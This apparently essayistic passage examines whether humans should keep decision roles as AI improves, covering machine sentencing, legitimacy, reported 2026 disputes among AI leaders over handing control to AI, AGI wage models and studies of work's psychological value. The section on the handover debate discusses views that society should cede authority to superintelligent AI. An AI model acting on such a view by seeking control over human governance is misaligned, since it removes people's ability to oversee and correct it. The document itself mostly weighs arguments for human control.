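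Suppose the sentencing system gives the burglar six years when one would have been fair, because it has learned to treat frequent changes of address as a sign of danger. No programmer wrote that rule. The officials who bought the system did not know about it, and they had good reason to trust the system's record. If a judge had made the same mistake, the burglar could point to her as the person responsible. She would have had to give her reasons, and an appeal court could have rejected them.

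People can close part of the gap by accepting responsibility in advance. A minister who introduces machine sentencing, knowing that it will sometimes go wrong, can promise to compensate the victims and to resign if there are too many. That promise would be worth having, but she would be answering for her decision to use the machine, not for the burglar's six-year sentence.

Adding a judge to approve each sentence may not help. If she approves two hundred in a morning, she is no more likely than the programmers to notice the rule about addresses, and the public would be wrong to blame her. A human decision can close the gap only if the person making it understands the case well enough to decide differently.

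Danaher suggests in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that some responsibility gaps may be welcome. When every option involves a serious wrong, the person who chooses has to live with it, and a machine could relieve them of that burden. A doctor with one intensive-care bed and two dying patients might be grateful. But the hospital should probably not become so comfortable with letting a machine choose that it stops asking why it has only one bed.

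This argument applies more widely than the other three. A self-driving car may kill a cyclist while its owner is asleep in the back, and a diagnostic system may miss a tumour it was expected to find. In both cases the manufacturer or the hospital can agree to pay and to fix the fault, which is much of what people want after an accident. Prison is different because the court harms the burglar deliberately, and he can reasonably demand that someone justify that harm to him.

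### Being judged by another person

In 2023, the philosopher John Tasioulas described a kind of solidarity in human judgment. When one person judges another, "they both possess, and have the opportunity to exercise, their rational natures". A judge and a burglar can both reason about how to act. The judge has to obey the same laws and could be put on trial herself. If the burglar tells her that he is ashamed, she understands what he means because she knows what shame is.

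A poor defendant may feel little solidarity with a judge who has never worried about the rent. Tasioulas could reply that the two share the ability to reason and choose, which does not depend on having similar lives.

A harder case is a burglar who prefers the machine, perhaps because it tends to give burglars shorter sentences. If the point of having a human judge is to show him respect, it seems he should be able to decline one, much as defendants in some countries can give up a jury trial. The argument would then support a right to a human judge, but not a rule that every judge must be human.

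A defender of such a rule would have to argue that other people also have a stake in it. Perhaps a community becomes worse if it can imprison its members without anyone having to face them. That argument is plausible for prison but much less so for a parking fine.

This kind of solidarity is hardly relevant to driving or diagnosis, because drivers and radiologists do not pass judgment on people. Patients may want sympathy from a person, but that is usually a preference about how they are cared for.

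### Power over citizens

Danaher would welcome machines taking over most work, but he worries about how they might affect government. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), he asks whether public decisions can keep their legitimacy when algorithms make or shape them. Legitimacy gives a decision-maker the right to decide for others, and it is separate from deciding well. A dietitian may know better than her neighbour what he should eat, but that doesn't give her the right to choose his meals.

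Danaher models his argument on the philosopher David Estlund's discussion of rule by experts. The case for such rule has three steps:

1. Some political decisions are better than others, whatever procedure produced them.
2. Some people are better than others at telling which these are.
3. Those people should therefore have the power to decide.

Estlund resists the third step, because knowing the right answer does not by itself entitle anyone to give orders. Those who have to obey need a justification they could reasonably accept. Danaher applies this argument to algorithms instead of experts. Citizens can at least question an expert, but they may be unable to follow an algorithm's reasoning, and would then have to live under decisions they could neither understand nor take part in.

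He considers two responses. One is to resist algorithms by keeping them out of public decisions, which would mean losing their benefits. The other is to accommodate them, for example by having people review what they do. He doubts either would work without sacrificing other things people value in public decision-making.

In 2013, a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing, among other evidence, a risk score from a program called COMPAS. Its maker treated the formula as a trade secret, and Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score whose workings he could not examine. He would have had this complaint even if the score were perfectly accurate. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence in 2016, noting that the judge had other reasons for it.

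Supporters of machine sentencing could answer that many countries do not elect their judges either. Those judges get their authority from laws that an elected parliament passed, and they must give reasons in public and accept appeals. A parliament could authorise an AI on similar terms and withdraw it if voters objected. That would address much of the worry about legitimacy, provided people understood the system well enough to know when to object. The legitimacy argument may therefore support human control over the whole system more than it supports a human decision in each case.

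Legitimacy matters for decisions that people have to live with whether they agree or not, such as a law that bans human driving or a public hospital's rule for allocating its last intensive-care bed. It matters little for a diagnosis that a patient is free to ignore, or for a self-driving car that its owner has chosen to ride in.

### The lives that a human decision could cost

If a machine decides better than a person, insisting on the person means accepting worse decisions, and somebody suffers from them. Suppose that out of every 1,000 patients with a certain cancer, the best doctors miss 50 and an AI misses 10. A hospital that lets only doctors diagnose will miss 40 more cancers for every 1,000 of these patients, and those 40 people could fairly object that their lives were put at risk for someone else's principle.

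About 40,000 people die on American roads in a typical recent year. If driverless cars could prevent half of those deaths, continuing to let people drive would mean about 20,000 preventable deaths a year. In *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, an article for Axios, Mills (2026) describes people at Anthropic and elsewhere who reason this way. In their view, it would be unreasonable and perhaps wrong for people to keep control once AI had proved better than they are at curing diseases or averting disasters.

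Human sentencing has victims as well. A defendant may spend an extra two years in prison only because he happened to get a harsh judge. A judge may also misread a dangerous man and release him, and that man may go on to hurt someone else. Knowing that a fellow rational being made the decision would be little comfort to either victim.

People sometimes accept deaths for the sake of a process. An adult may refuse a blood transfusion that would save her, though she risks only her own life. Elections are a closer comparison. Voters sometimes choose a government that runs the health service worse than a panel of experts would, and some patients probably die as a result, but few people would abolish elections for that reason. So putting process ahead of lives can't always be irrational. It is much harder to justify when the decision is about a tumour and the patient just wants the right answer.

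Susskind argues that any defence of human decisions that also counts outcomes must eventually give way. Suppose someone gives a value P to having a person decide, and G is how much better the outcome would be if the machine decided. She keeps the person as long as

P > G.

As machines improve, G grows, and Susskind thinks it must exceed P at some level of performance. Only people who give outcomes no weight can hold out indefinitely, and he expects very good machines to test their convictions too.

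This seems right for medicine, but it assumes that G can always grow large enough. If bad sentencing does a limited amount of damage, even a perfect machine can bring only a limited gain, and someone who cares a lot about human judgment could take outcomes into account and still always prefer a human judge. The possible gain is enormous on the roads and in hospitals. That may be one reason why people who would happily take a driverless taxi would still want a human judge.

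Susskind also warns that some arguments that seem to be about process are really about outcomes. One is the argument that people should decide because they can explain their decisions. A doctor explaining how she reached a diagnosis may start with the textbook but end by appealing to instinct, and an AI might eventually give clearer explanations than she does.

A compromise is to let the machine advise and the person decide. This leads to more deaths than letting the machine decide only when the person wrongly overrules it, and experiments can measure how often that happens. But as the machine gets better, a conscientious judge has more and more reason to follow it. If she ends up agreeing with it every time, her role in the burglar's case is mainly a formality.

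### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about how much control people should hand over to AI. Early in the month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that offering people a cure for cancer in return for losing "all agency and control and voice" would be "a terrible sales pitch", as The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports.

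Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, joined the debate on 22 November, after an Anthropic employee announced that he had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," Wang wrote. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reports that he also criticised the "lazy thinking" of people in the industry who treat superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as inevitable. He found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of AI a thousand times more capable than people in every field. That is a prediction about control, while his objection to a handover is about what people should accept.

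The Axios report of 25 November named Anthropic, which neither man did. Mills, citing people familiar with internal discussions, wrote that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that people will safely give up authority to superintelligent systems, and often should. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told her that the view was "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, though not everyone who expected a handover thought it would be good.

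The report also collected past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge" even if people decided worse, which is a process argument. Anthropic responded that he had often called for human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

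Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished governing society from completing a task. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*, quotes him as writing that handing governance to AI would be "a terrible idea". Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that he compared doing so to autocracy, which would not be justified even if it made decisions more efficiently. He wrote that society should never give up "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security.

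His view of giving AI more agency in tasks was "mixed". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quotes him as saying that doing so is "clearly desirable in many cases and will save a lot of lives", with examples such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish. But he accepted that companies might need to slow or stop some uses to limit job losses, and that limits might be needed on how far AI builds its own successors without human supervision.

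The distinction fits most of the remarks that Axios collected. Someone can want AI to drive every car without wanting it to write the traffic laws. The distinction fits less well with Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. There he imagined one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. He added that their judgments could derive from human values, but deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. As The Straits Times points out, his reply did not address his earlier remarks. Axios stood by its report, which was partly about what his employees think, and his denial cannot settle what they think.

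Criminal sentencing also shows that the distinction between performing a task and governing needs a clearer test. Software could complete the whole task of reading a file and choosing a number of months, but sentencing is also one of the most serious things a government does to a citizen. It is governing because the offender has to obey. By that test, a diagnosis is a task, whereas deciding who gets the last intensive-care bed is partly governing, even if the same program does both.

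Altman, too, called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", so he and Amodei agree more than their dispute suggests. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based" positioning because they talked about human control while building much the same products. All of them have a commercial interest, and Anthropic had listed its shares only the week before. On 30 November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman made a more concrete proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

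The journalist Garrison Lovely argues in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026) that Amodei's appeal to democracy counts against his own company. Lovely says that Anthropic and its competitors are trying to replace people with machines, that "no one voted for this", and that no one would. His claim about how people would vote is a guess, but the lack of a vote is a fair objection to any argument that relies on legitimacy. If AI will change society as much as Amodei expects, the decision to build it looks more like governing than completing a task.

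### Burnham's call for human control

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, took up the question on 30 November, when he told a parliamentary committee that humans had to remain in control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives his principle as "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He wants countries to agree on it, along with four guardrails, in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027:

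- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham's reasons were mostly about outcomes. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript published by the MP who questioned him, Burnham quotes a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. Someone who thought machines should decide everything could share that fear, because a machine that nobody can correct may stop deciding well. Burnham came closer to an argument from legitimacy when he said that elected governments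 serving the public must shape AI's future.

His first guardrail would require people to monitor the AI and be able to intervene, but it would not require them to make any particular decision. If Parliament told an AI to sentence burglars, and officials could monitor it and switch it off, the system could meet that guardrail without a human judge.

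## Would the remaining human work pay a living wage?

A country that reserves sentencing for human judges can also set their salaries by law. Most other people would have to live on whatever employers would pay them in competition with machines. Some economists expect those wages to be higher than today's, while others think they could be less than a person needs to survive. They disagree largely because they make different assumptions about what will be scarce.

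### Comparative advantage

The usual reason for expecting some work to remain is *comparative advantage*. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if she gives up less than others do by doing it, even if they do it better.

Suppose a hospital has one AI server and one doctor, who can each either read scans or talk to patients about their results.

| | Scans per hour | Conversations per hour | Scans given up per conversation |
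|---|---|---|---|
| AI server | 60 | 12 | 5 |
| Doctor | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The AI server is much better than the doctor at both talking to patients and reading scans. If six patients an hour need to talk to somebody, the server can see them all in half an hour and read 30 scans in the other half. But if the doctor sees two of the six, the server has time to read 40 scans, so employing the doctor gets the hospital ten more scans an hour.

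In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economist Noah Smith argues that most people could still have well-paid jobs, many of them much like today's. AI runs on computing power, or compute, which will always be limited, so the owners of compute will want to save it for its most valuable uses and leave other work to people. Smith thinks this would be true however much compute there was, because a richer society would keep finding more valuable things to do with it.

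Comparative advantage means people would still have work, but it doesn't guarantee a living wage. If a doctor saves a hospital ten minutes of server time for each hour she works, the hospital will pay her no more per hour than those ten minutes cost. When a server rents for $300 an hour, she can earn up to $50 an hour. If the rent falls to $6, she can earn at most $1, even though her comparative advantage is the same. As Barnett (2025) points out in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, anyone can find a job by accepting low enough pay.

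Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but motor vehicles replaced them anyway. Smith explains that the land for their stables and the time people spent looking after them had become more valuable for other purposes. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that people still keep horses, mostly for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car.

Smith therefore accepts that comparative advantage protects people only if something limits AI without also limiting them. A shortage of chips would limit only AI, but a shortage of energy or land would also limit people, who need both to live. He favours laws to stop data centres from taking too much of either.

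### Restrepo's model

Restrepo, the Yale economist who doubts that the human touch is irreplaceable, has worked out what people would earn if compute could do every kind of work. In his model, people and machines can both contribute to a given kind of work, and the amount they get done is

X = L + Q/α.

Here L is the amount of human labour, Q is the compute used for the same work, and α is the compute it takes to match one person. His two main assumptions are that α, however large, is finite for every kind of work (which is how he defines AGI) and that the world's total compute grows without limit.

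Restrepo then divides work into two types. *Bottleneck work* has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, since otherwise its price would rise without limit. His examples include producing food and energy, advancing science and keeping order. *Supplementary work* can stay at the same level while the economy grows around it, without becoming impossibly expensive. It may include arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support, the work of judges and, he suspects, academic economics. On his podcast with fellow economist Seth Benzell, Andrey Fradkin complains that the term "bottleneck" is confusing (Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*). People usually use it to mean a step in a process where the AI gets stuck and needs a human, which is not what Restrepo means.

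Restrepo shows that machines would eventually do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. If people did all the farming and machines did everything else, growth in compute would produce more energy and housing but no more food. Food would become so expensive that moving compute into farming would be profitable. People might go on farming alongside the machines, but the food supply would no longer depend on human work.

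Restrepo argues that this is consistent with comparative advantage, which does not require each side to specialise completely, though many people think it does. In his model, AI is like a very large country trading with a small one. The large country often makes both goods in that situation, and its costs set the prices.

From then on a worker is worth the compute she saves, like the doctor with her ten minutes of server time. Restrepo's formula for the wage is

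wage = A × CEU.

A is the value of what one more unit of compute can produce. CEU, or compute-equivalent units, is the compute needed to replace a worker in the most demanding task she can do. People who do only supplementary work that has not been automated earn less than the value of what that compute could produce, because an employer who had to pay them more would automate the work. Restrepo argues that these jobs survive because so many people are available to do them that their wages are too low to make automation worthwhile.

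### Labour's share of a growing economy

Wages in this model have a ceiling, but output grows as fast as compute does. The labour share therefore falls towards zero. Restrepo gives an upper bound for it:

labour share ≤ H / (Q + H).

H is the compute it would take to replace everyone, and Q is now all the compute that machines have. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations per second. Taking 10¹⁷ for each of 8 billion people gives H = 8 × 10²⁶ operations per second.

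| Total machine compute (operations per second) | Most that workers could receive |
|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 99.9999% of income |
| 10²⁷ | 44% |
| 10³⁰ | 0.08% |

These figures are only illustrative. The first row uses Restrepo's figure for the world's present computing capacity, but the bound applies only once machines can do all the bottleneck work, so it isn't useful for estimating wages today. The estimates of the brain's compute are also a poor guide to how much compute a job requires. If replacing a nurse took a hundredth of the compute her brain uses, the last figure would be about 0.0008%.

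Small mistakes in these numbers can greatly change the bound. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, gives 10¹⁸ as the computing power of all human brains combined, but Restrepo gives it as a high estimate for one brain. With Lichtenberg's figure, the bound would already be about 0.1%.

By Restrepo's figures, the world's compute grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007. At that pace, it would take about 80 years to get from 10²¹ to 10³⁰. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object in *Discussion*, a response to his paper, that he takes this growth for granted. The yearly improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018, although the chips used for AI kept improving for longer. They also cite an estimate that, for tasks computer vision can already do, employing people would still make sense for decades even if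 the cost of automation halved every year.

Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) argues that a fall in the labour share from 60% to 30% is far more plausible than a fall to zero. If people keep even a small advantage in some tasks, labour's share vanishes only if investors keep adding machines forever, no matter how many already exist. A shortage of land could make them stop. Fast progress could too, because investors demand a higher return on AI hardware that soon becomes obsolete.

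Benzell thinks there is a better than 90% chance that labour's share of income will fall a long way within a century of AGI, perhaps to between 5% and 20%. He puts the chance of it falling below 1% at less than 10%. As an example of a payment no machine could collect, he cites a Jewish ceremony in which a family gives a priest five silver coins for their firstborn son, though Fradkin finds it very easy to imagine a virtual priest.

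### Higher wages from a smaller share

Wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls. In the Forethought essay, Trammell points out that Italians earn only a small part of the world's income, but more than they would if they were the only people in the world. According to *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), the American labour share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. Yet by Noahpinion's figures, the median American earned about 50% more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation. Under full automation, labour's share could fall much further while wages still rose. If output grew from 100 to 100,000 while total wages grew from 60 to 90, workers would be paid 50% more, but their share would fall from 60% to 0.09%.

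*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) calculates when AI would lower the labour share, which is the fraction of total income that goes to workers, without lowering wages. The result depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how readily employers switch between workers and AI when one becomes cheaper. In the paper's model, adding AI lowers the labour share once the elasticity is above 1, but lowers wages only once it is above about 3. Between those values, workers get a smaller share of income but higher pay, at least if nothing else changes.

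Restrepo argues that average wages would be higher after AGI than before it. If a thousand workers moved to a zone without AGI and worked as they used to, they would produce as much as they did before AGI. If they were producing less than that in the AGI economy, moving them would raise total output. But Restrepo assumes a competitive economy, which already arranges work to produce as much as possible and pays workers what their work is worth. So their work must be worth at least as much in the AGI economy as it was before, and they must earn at least as much for it.

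The argument covers only the total, so some workers could still earn much less while others earned more. If a lack of compute is holding automation back, Restrepo expects wages to change gradually. If companies have plenty of compute and are waiting for better software, a group of workers may be very well paid until software can do the last task that only they could do. Lichtenberg sees something similar in data centre construction, where workers earn an average of about $81,800, roughly 32% more than on other sites, and some electricians make $260,000.

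The zone would also need land and materials. Benzell objects that its inhabitants might look for wood to make tools and find that the AI had used it all. Restrepo concedes that the argument fails if resources other than compute and skill are scarce. He expects the damage to be limited, partly because AGI would help to supply more energy and usable land. Even if it did not, he says, the total income from wages and land would still rise, and people own the land too. But people who rent their homes and own no land might not share in that gain.

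Thompson and colleagues call the gains to workers "much less assured". Restrepo's proof compares full automation with an economy that has no automation, but today's workers already use many machines. Thompson and colleagues add that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. The owners of AI companies might also become powerful enough to pay workers less than their work is worth.

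### The race between automation and investment

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) start from an economy in which machines already do many tasks. They rank tasks by how much compute a machine needs to do them, and assume that automation proceeds from the tasks that need the least compute to those that need the most.

Each step of automation raises wages by making the economy more productive, but also lowers them by crowding workers into the tasks that are left. The productivity gain is larger at first, but the crowding effect later outweighs it. In one example, where capital is ten times as plentiful as labour, wages climb steeply until machines can do a little over 80% of tasks, and then fall by about 85%.

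Investment can keep wages from falling, because workers in the remaining tasks become more valuable as machinery becomes more plentiful. If some tasks always remain too hard for machines, wages depend on how fast the share of tasks that only people can do is shrinking. With the values Korinek and Suh use, wages grow faster as automation speeds up, until that share is shrinking by 9% a year. Between 9% and 18%, wages still grow in the long run, but faster automation slows their growth. Above 18%, investment can't keep up with automation and wages collapse. In their "business as usual" scenario, the share shrinks by 1% a year and wages grow by about 2%.

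If there is a limit to how hard human tasks can be, machines eventually reach it, and no amount of saving can prevent wages from collapsing. The brain's finite computing power is a reason to expect such a limit. In one simulation, where full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In another scenario, a burst of automation stops short of the hardest tasks, and wages collapse but start growing again around the ninth year, which is longer than most households could wait.

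When wages collapse in this model, they fall to the return on capital, which may still be enough to live on. With Korinek and Suh's starting values, wages fall by nearly two thirds. Someone earning $60,000 would end up with about $21,000, and their pay would stay at that level while the economy grew by 18% a year.

Workers in the model would earn that same lower wage if there were no machines at all, so Korinek and Suh disagree with Restrepo less than they first appear to. As Restrepo argues, workers under full automation could earn at least as much as they would in an economy without machines, but they could still earn much less than they do now. For anyone with a mortgage, the comparison with today matters more, so Thompson and colleagues seem right to doubt his reassurance.

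Governments could keep wages up by slowing automation or reserving jobs such as judge and priest for people. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, this works and reduces output only slightly at first, but eventually the economy produces only a tiny fraction of what it otherwise could.

### Whether wages could fall below subsistence

Barnett fears a larger fall. Before he co-wrote Mechanize's optimistic essay about life after work, he published his argument at the research group Epoch AI. He guessed that there was about a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. His argument depends on something that the economy needs and nobody can make more of, such as land. He writes output as

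Y = A Lᵃ Kᵇ Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1.

Here A is the level of technology, L is labour (including AI workers), K is capital and W is land. If labour and capital both grow by a factor of n while land and technology stay the same, wages are multiplied by n⁻ᶜ. With c = 0.1, a thousandfold increase in AI workers and their equipment would halve wages, and a millionfold increase would cut them to a quarter.

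Better technology could make up for this. A thousandfold expansion that also doubled productivity would leave wages where they were. Barnett thinks innovation may well keep wages up for many years, but he doesn't think it can do so forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

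That is persuasive about the very distant future, but it hardly supports a 1 in 3 chance within 20 years. The 20-year forecast has to depend on another of his arguments, that AI workers could multiply much faster than the railways and factories they need to be productive. He admits that AI could also help build railways and factories faster.

In the past, starvation put a floor under wages. If they fell below subsistence, people died, labour became scarcer and wages recovered. Under full automation, the floor would be the cost of running AI workers, which could be far lower. AI workers could also make food more expensive, because data centres can compete with farms for land. Korinek and Suh find a similar problem when they add to their model a fixed resource that earns 10% of income. Wages peak after about ten years and fall to the return on capital after 25, even though there are always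 tasks that machines cannot do. They find that automated research could raise wages again, though they expect scarce resources to limit that eventually.

Barnett's pessimistic forecast is only about wages, and he is still broadly optimistic about living standards. Benzell is more hopeful about wages. He gave a 70% chance that the average real wage would be higher a century after AGI than it is today, and raised this to 71% after discussing Restrepo's paper. That seems about as much as such an abstract model should change anyone's estimate. Comparative advantage makes it likely that people could find some work, but it would be unwise to count on that work paying enough to live on.

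### Work that nobody would miss

Restrepo ends his paper by discussing the sense of contribution that people get from work. "Today, if half of us stopped working, the economy would collapse," he writes, but in the AGI world "we would not be missed." By his formula, with machine compute at 10³⁰, the work of all 8 billion people would be worth at most 0.08% of output. If everyone stopped working at once, an economy growing by 18% a year would make up the loss in less than two days.

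A hospital that loses a nurse today replaces her with another nurse, so she can reasonably feel that nurses like her keep the hospital running. In Restrepo's economy, she might earn more than she does now but know that nobody's standard of living depended on her coming to work.

But national output is a crude measure of what people do for one another. A cook in a small hotel would please as many guests as she does now, no matter how many power stations robots had built. Restrepo himself thinks hospitality and live performance could continue to offer "familiar and meaningful work". Thompson and colleagues suggest that as people's basic needs are met, they may want work more for its own sake, as a way to create or keep learning.

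People in bottleneck work might find the change harder, because an economy today cannot do without their jobs. A farmer who is proud of feeding the country would know that people would eat just as well if he stopped, whereas a cook who likes to see her guests enjoy their dinner could carry on much as before.

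## Can income and free time replace what work provides?

Whether Restrepo's farmer would mind not being missed is partly a question for psychologists, who have studied people without work since the 1930s. Nobody has been able to study life under full automation. The closest case would be the nurse who leaves her ward on full pay for life, in a country where everyone else has also stopped working on full pay. Researchers have instead studied people who lost their jobs, retired, won a lottery or took part in a cash experiment.

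### Jahoda's theory of what a job supplies

In the early 1930s, the social psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose only large employer, a textile factory, had closed. Jahoda called the villagers' new free time a "tragic gift", because they mostly squandered it. One woman said that getting back to the factory would make her happier than anything, and "not only for the money".

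Jahoda later set out a theory of what such people had lost. Pay is the *manifest* function of a job, the one people mention when someone asks why they work. She thought a job also has five *latent* functions, which few people have in mind when they apply for one:

- time structure, because people with a job have to get up at a set hour and know when the weekend starts;
- social contact with people outside the family;
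- collective purpose, meaning a sense of being useful to others as part of something larger;
- status, since almost any job brings more respect than unemployment does;
- activity, because most people do less when nobody sets them goals.

Jahoda's list overlaps with the goods of work that Gheaus and Herzog describe, but her claim was about mental health. She held that people need all five functions to stay well, and that hobbies and volunteering can seldom supply enough of them. If she was right, a guaranteed income would replace the pay from work but not the other five functions.

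*Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (Paul, Scholl and colleagues, 2023) tested the theory by combining the results of 106 studies. Employed people reported more of all five latent functions than unemployed people did. Each function was also linked to better mental health, even after allowing for the others. Money had the largest coefficient, at 0.20, followed by purpose (0.16), time structure (0.15) and status (0.13). Contact (0.05) and activity (0.03) added little. Jahoda seems to have been wrong to expect that money would matter much less in a modern welfare state.

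The six functions together explained 19% of the variation in mental health. The data came mainly from Australia, North America and western Europe. A bigger problem is that these are correlations. Someone who is already depressed is more likely to lose her job and to feel that her life has no purpose.

Some researchers have followed the same people over time. Selenko, Batinic and Paul (2011), in *Does latent deprivation lead to psychological distress?*, surveyed about a thousand people in four waves and found the differences in distress that the theory predicts. Zechmann and Paul (2019) surveyed people six times as they moved from unemployment into new jobs. People felt more competent once they were working again, and this improved their mental health, so competence may belong on Jahoda's list. But people who find a job also start earning, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement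 comes from the wage.

### Paid work against equal cash

An experiment can separate the effect of having a job from the effect of its pay by giving some people a job and others the same money without one. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues did this in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022) with 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh, where refugees have no legal right to work. They randomly assigned blocks of the camps to three groups.

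The first group got a part-time job for eight weeks. On about three days a week, they went round their block four times and recorded on picture sheets what fifteen neighbours were doing. The work took around two and a half hours a day and paid 450 taka (about $5.30) a week. The second group received the same amount for answering a five-minute survey each week, and the third answered the survey for 50 taka.

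The researchers combined seven measures, including depression, stress, life satisfaction and self-worth, into one index. Compared with the third group, the job raised the index by 0.21. The cash raised it by 0.06, which is too little to distinguish from no effect. The job reduced the severity of depression by 0.24 standard deviations, while a year of weekly counselling for refugee mothers in the Bangladesh camps had reduced it by 0.15. The workers also did better on memory and arithmetic tests, and a wish to please their employer can't explain that improvement.

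After the eight weeks, Hussam and colleagues offered the workers one more week at whatever wage they would accept. About 70% were willing to work it for no pay. More than half would choose the unpaid week over 200 taka, about the average refugee's savings, for answering a short survey. The offers were real, and nearly everyone who wanted the extra week completed it.

The reason the job helped is less clear. There was little evidence that it helped by giving people a timetable and company, as Jahoda's theory would suggest. Workers randomly chosen to receive a calendar of their working days felt no better than those who learned their schedule week by week. The workers had hardly more conversations than the cash group, and people who had been most idle before the experiment did not gain more than the rest. People's sense of their worth to their families did change. Men who got the job ranked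 themselves higher in the family than before, while men who got only cash seem to have ranked themselves lower. Women in both groups ranked themselves higher than before.

Doing the work also seems to have mattered more than having the job. Well-being fell by about 0.1 standard deviations for each day since a person last worked. This casts doubt on proposals to keep people on salaries with little to do, such as keeping hospital doctors to read out and sign a machine's findings.

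The experiment is the best evidence that work can do people good apart from the wage, but a refugee camp is very different from a rich automated society. At the start, 78% of the participants counted as depressed on the screening test. They had fled mass killing, could not travel freely and had very little to do. The job was easy and the employer was kind. Everyone also knew about the three groups, so some people who received cash without work may have been disappointed that others got the job. A retired accountant with a garden, a library and a pension has far better ways to spend the day than a refugee does, and might not miss having such a job.

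### Extra money for people who mostly kept their jobs

Cash trials in rich countries have the opposite limitation. The participants live in ordinary circumstances, but hardly any stop working. In the largest recent American trial, run by OpenResearch, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, while a comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Participants were between 21 and 40, and the larger payments raised recipients' household income by about 40%. OpenAI provided $24 million of the nearly $40 million in payments, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has often said that AI may make some form of basic income necessary.

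Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) report in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* that the payments reduced the proportion of people in work by 3.9 percentage points and working time by one to two hours a week. Participants used the extra time mostly for leisure and did not spend noticeably more time on childcare, exercise or self-improvement. Bertrand Russell hoped that people with more rest would take up active pleasures, but an extra hour or two a week is too little to test that.

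The trial is a somewhat better test of the idea that people with an income of their own could refuse bad jobs. The researchers asked detailed questions about pay and conditions and found not even a small improvement in the quality of participants' jobs. But $1,000 a month is not enough for most people to live on, and everyone knew the payments would stop after three years, so it would have been rash to rely on them to quit a bad job.

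Participants felt better in the first year, but their well-being then fell back to the comparison group's level. Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *Does Income Affect Health?*, found the same for stress and mental health. Some smaller trials have been more encouraging. In *Impact of Guaranteed Income on Health, Finances, and Agency*, 131 people in Stockton, California, who received $500 a month for two years reported less mental distress than 200 who did not. *Improvements in stress and sleep following 24-months of Guaranteed Income* (2026) found that distress was still lower after two years in a trial among Black women in Georgia.

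Finland's trial of 2017 and 2018 is closer to the question because all 2,000 recipients were unemployed when it started. They received €560 a month whether or not they looked for work. In a survey, recipients reported more satisfaction with life and less mental strain than other unemployed people, but most people in the trial did not answer it, so the difference may partly reflect who replied. The payment was about as large as the basic unemployment benefit it replaced, so if the effect is real, it may have come less from extra money than from recipients no longer having to prove to an official that they deserved the money.

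Lottery winners can receive much larger sums, and they keep them. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) analysed 3,362 survey responses from Swedish lottery players, collected 5 to 22 years after the draw, and compared people who had the same chance of winning but won different amounts. Each $100,000 won raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and the effect showed no sign of fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller and could have been zero.

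Money makes people slightly more satisfied with their lives for a long time. This doesn't show that they can do without work, because the lottery winners mostly kept their jobs. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, found that someone who won a million kronor, about $140,000, earned roughly 80,000 kronor less over the next ten years, a yearly drop of about 5% of an average income. Perhaps the winners liked working, but they may also have needed the income, since $140,000 is far too little for a 45-year-old to retire on.

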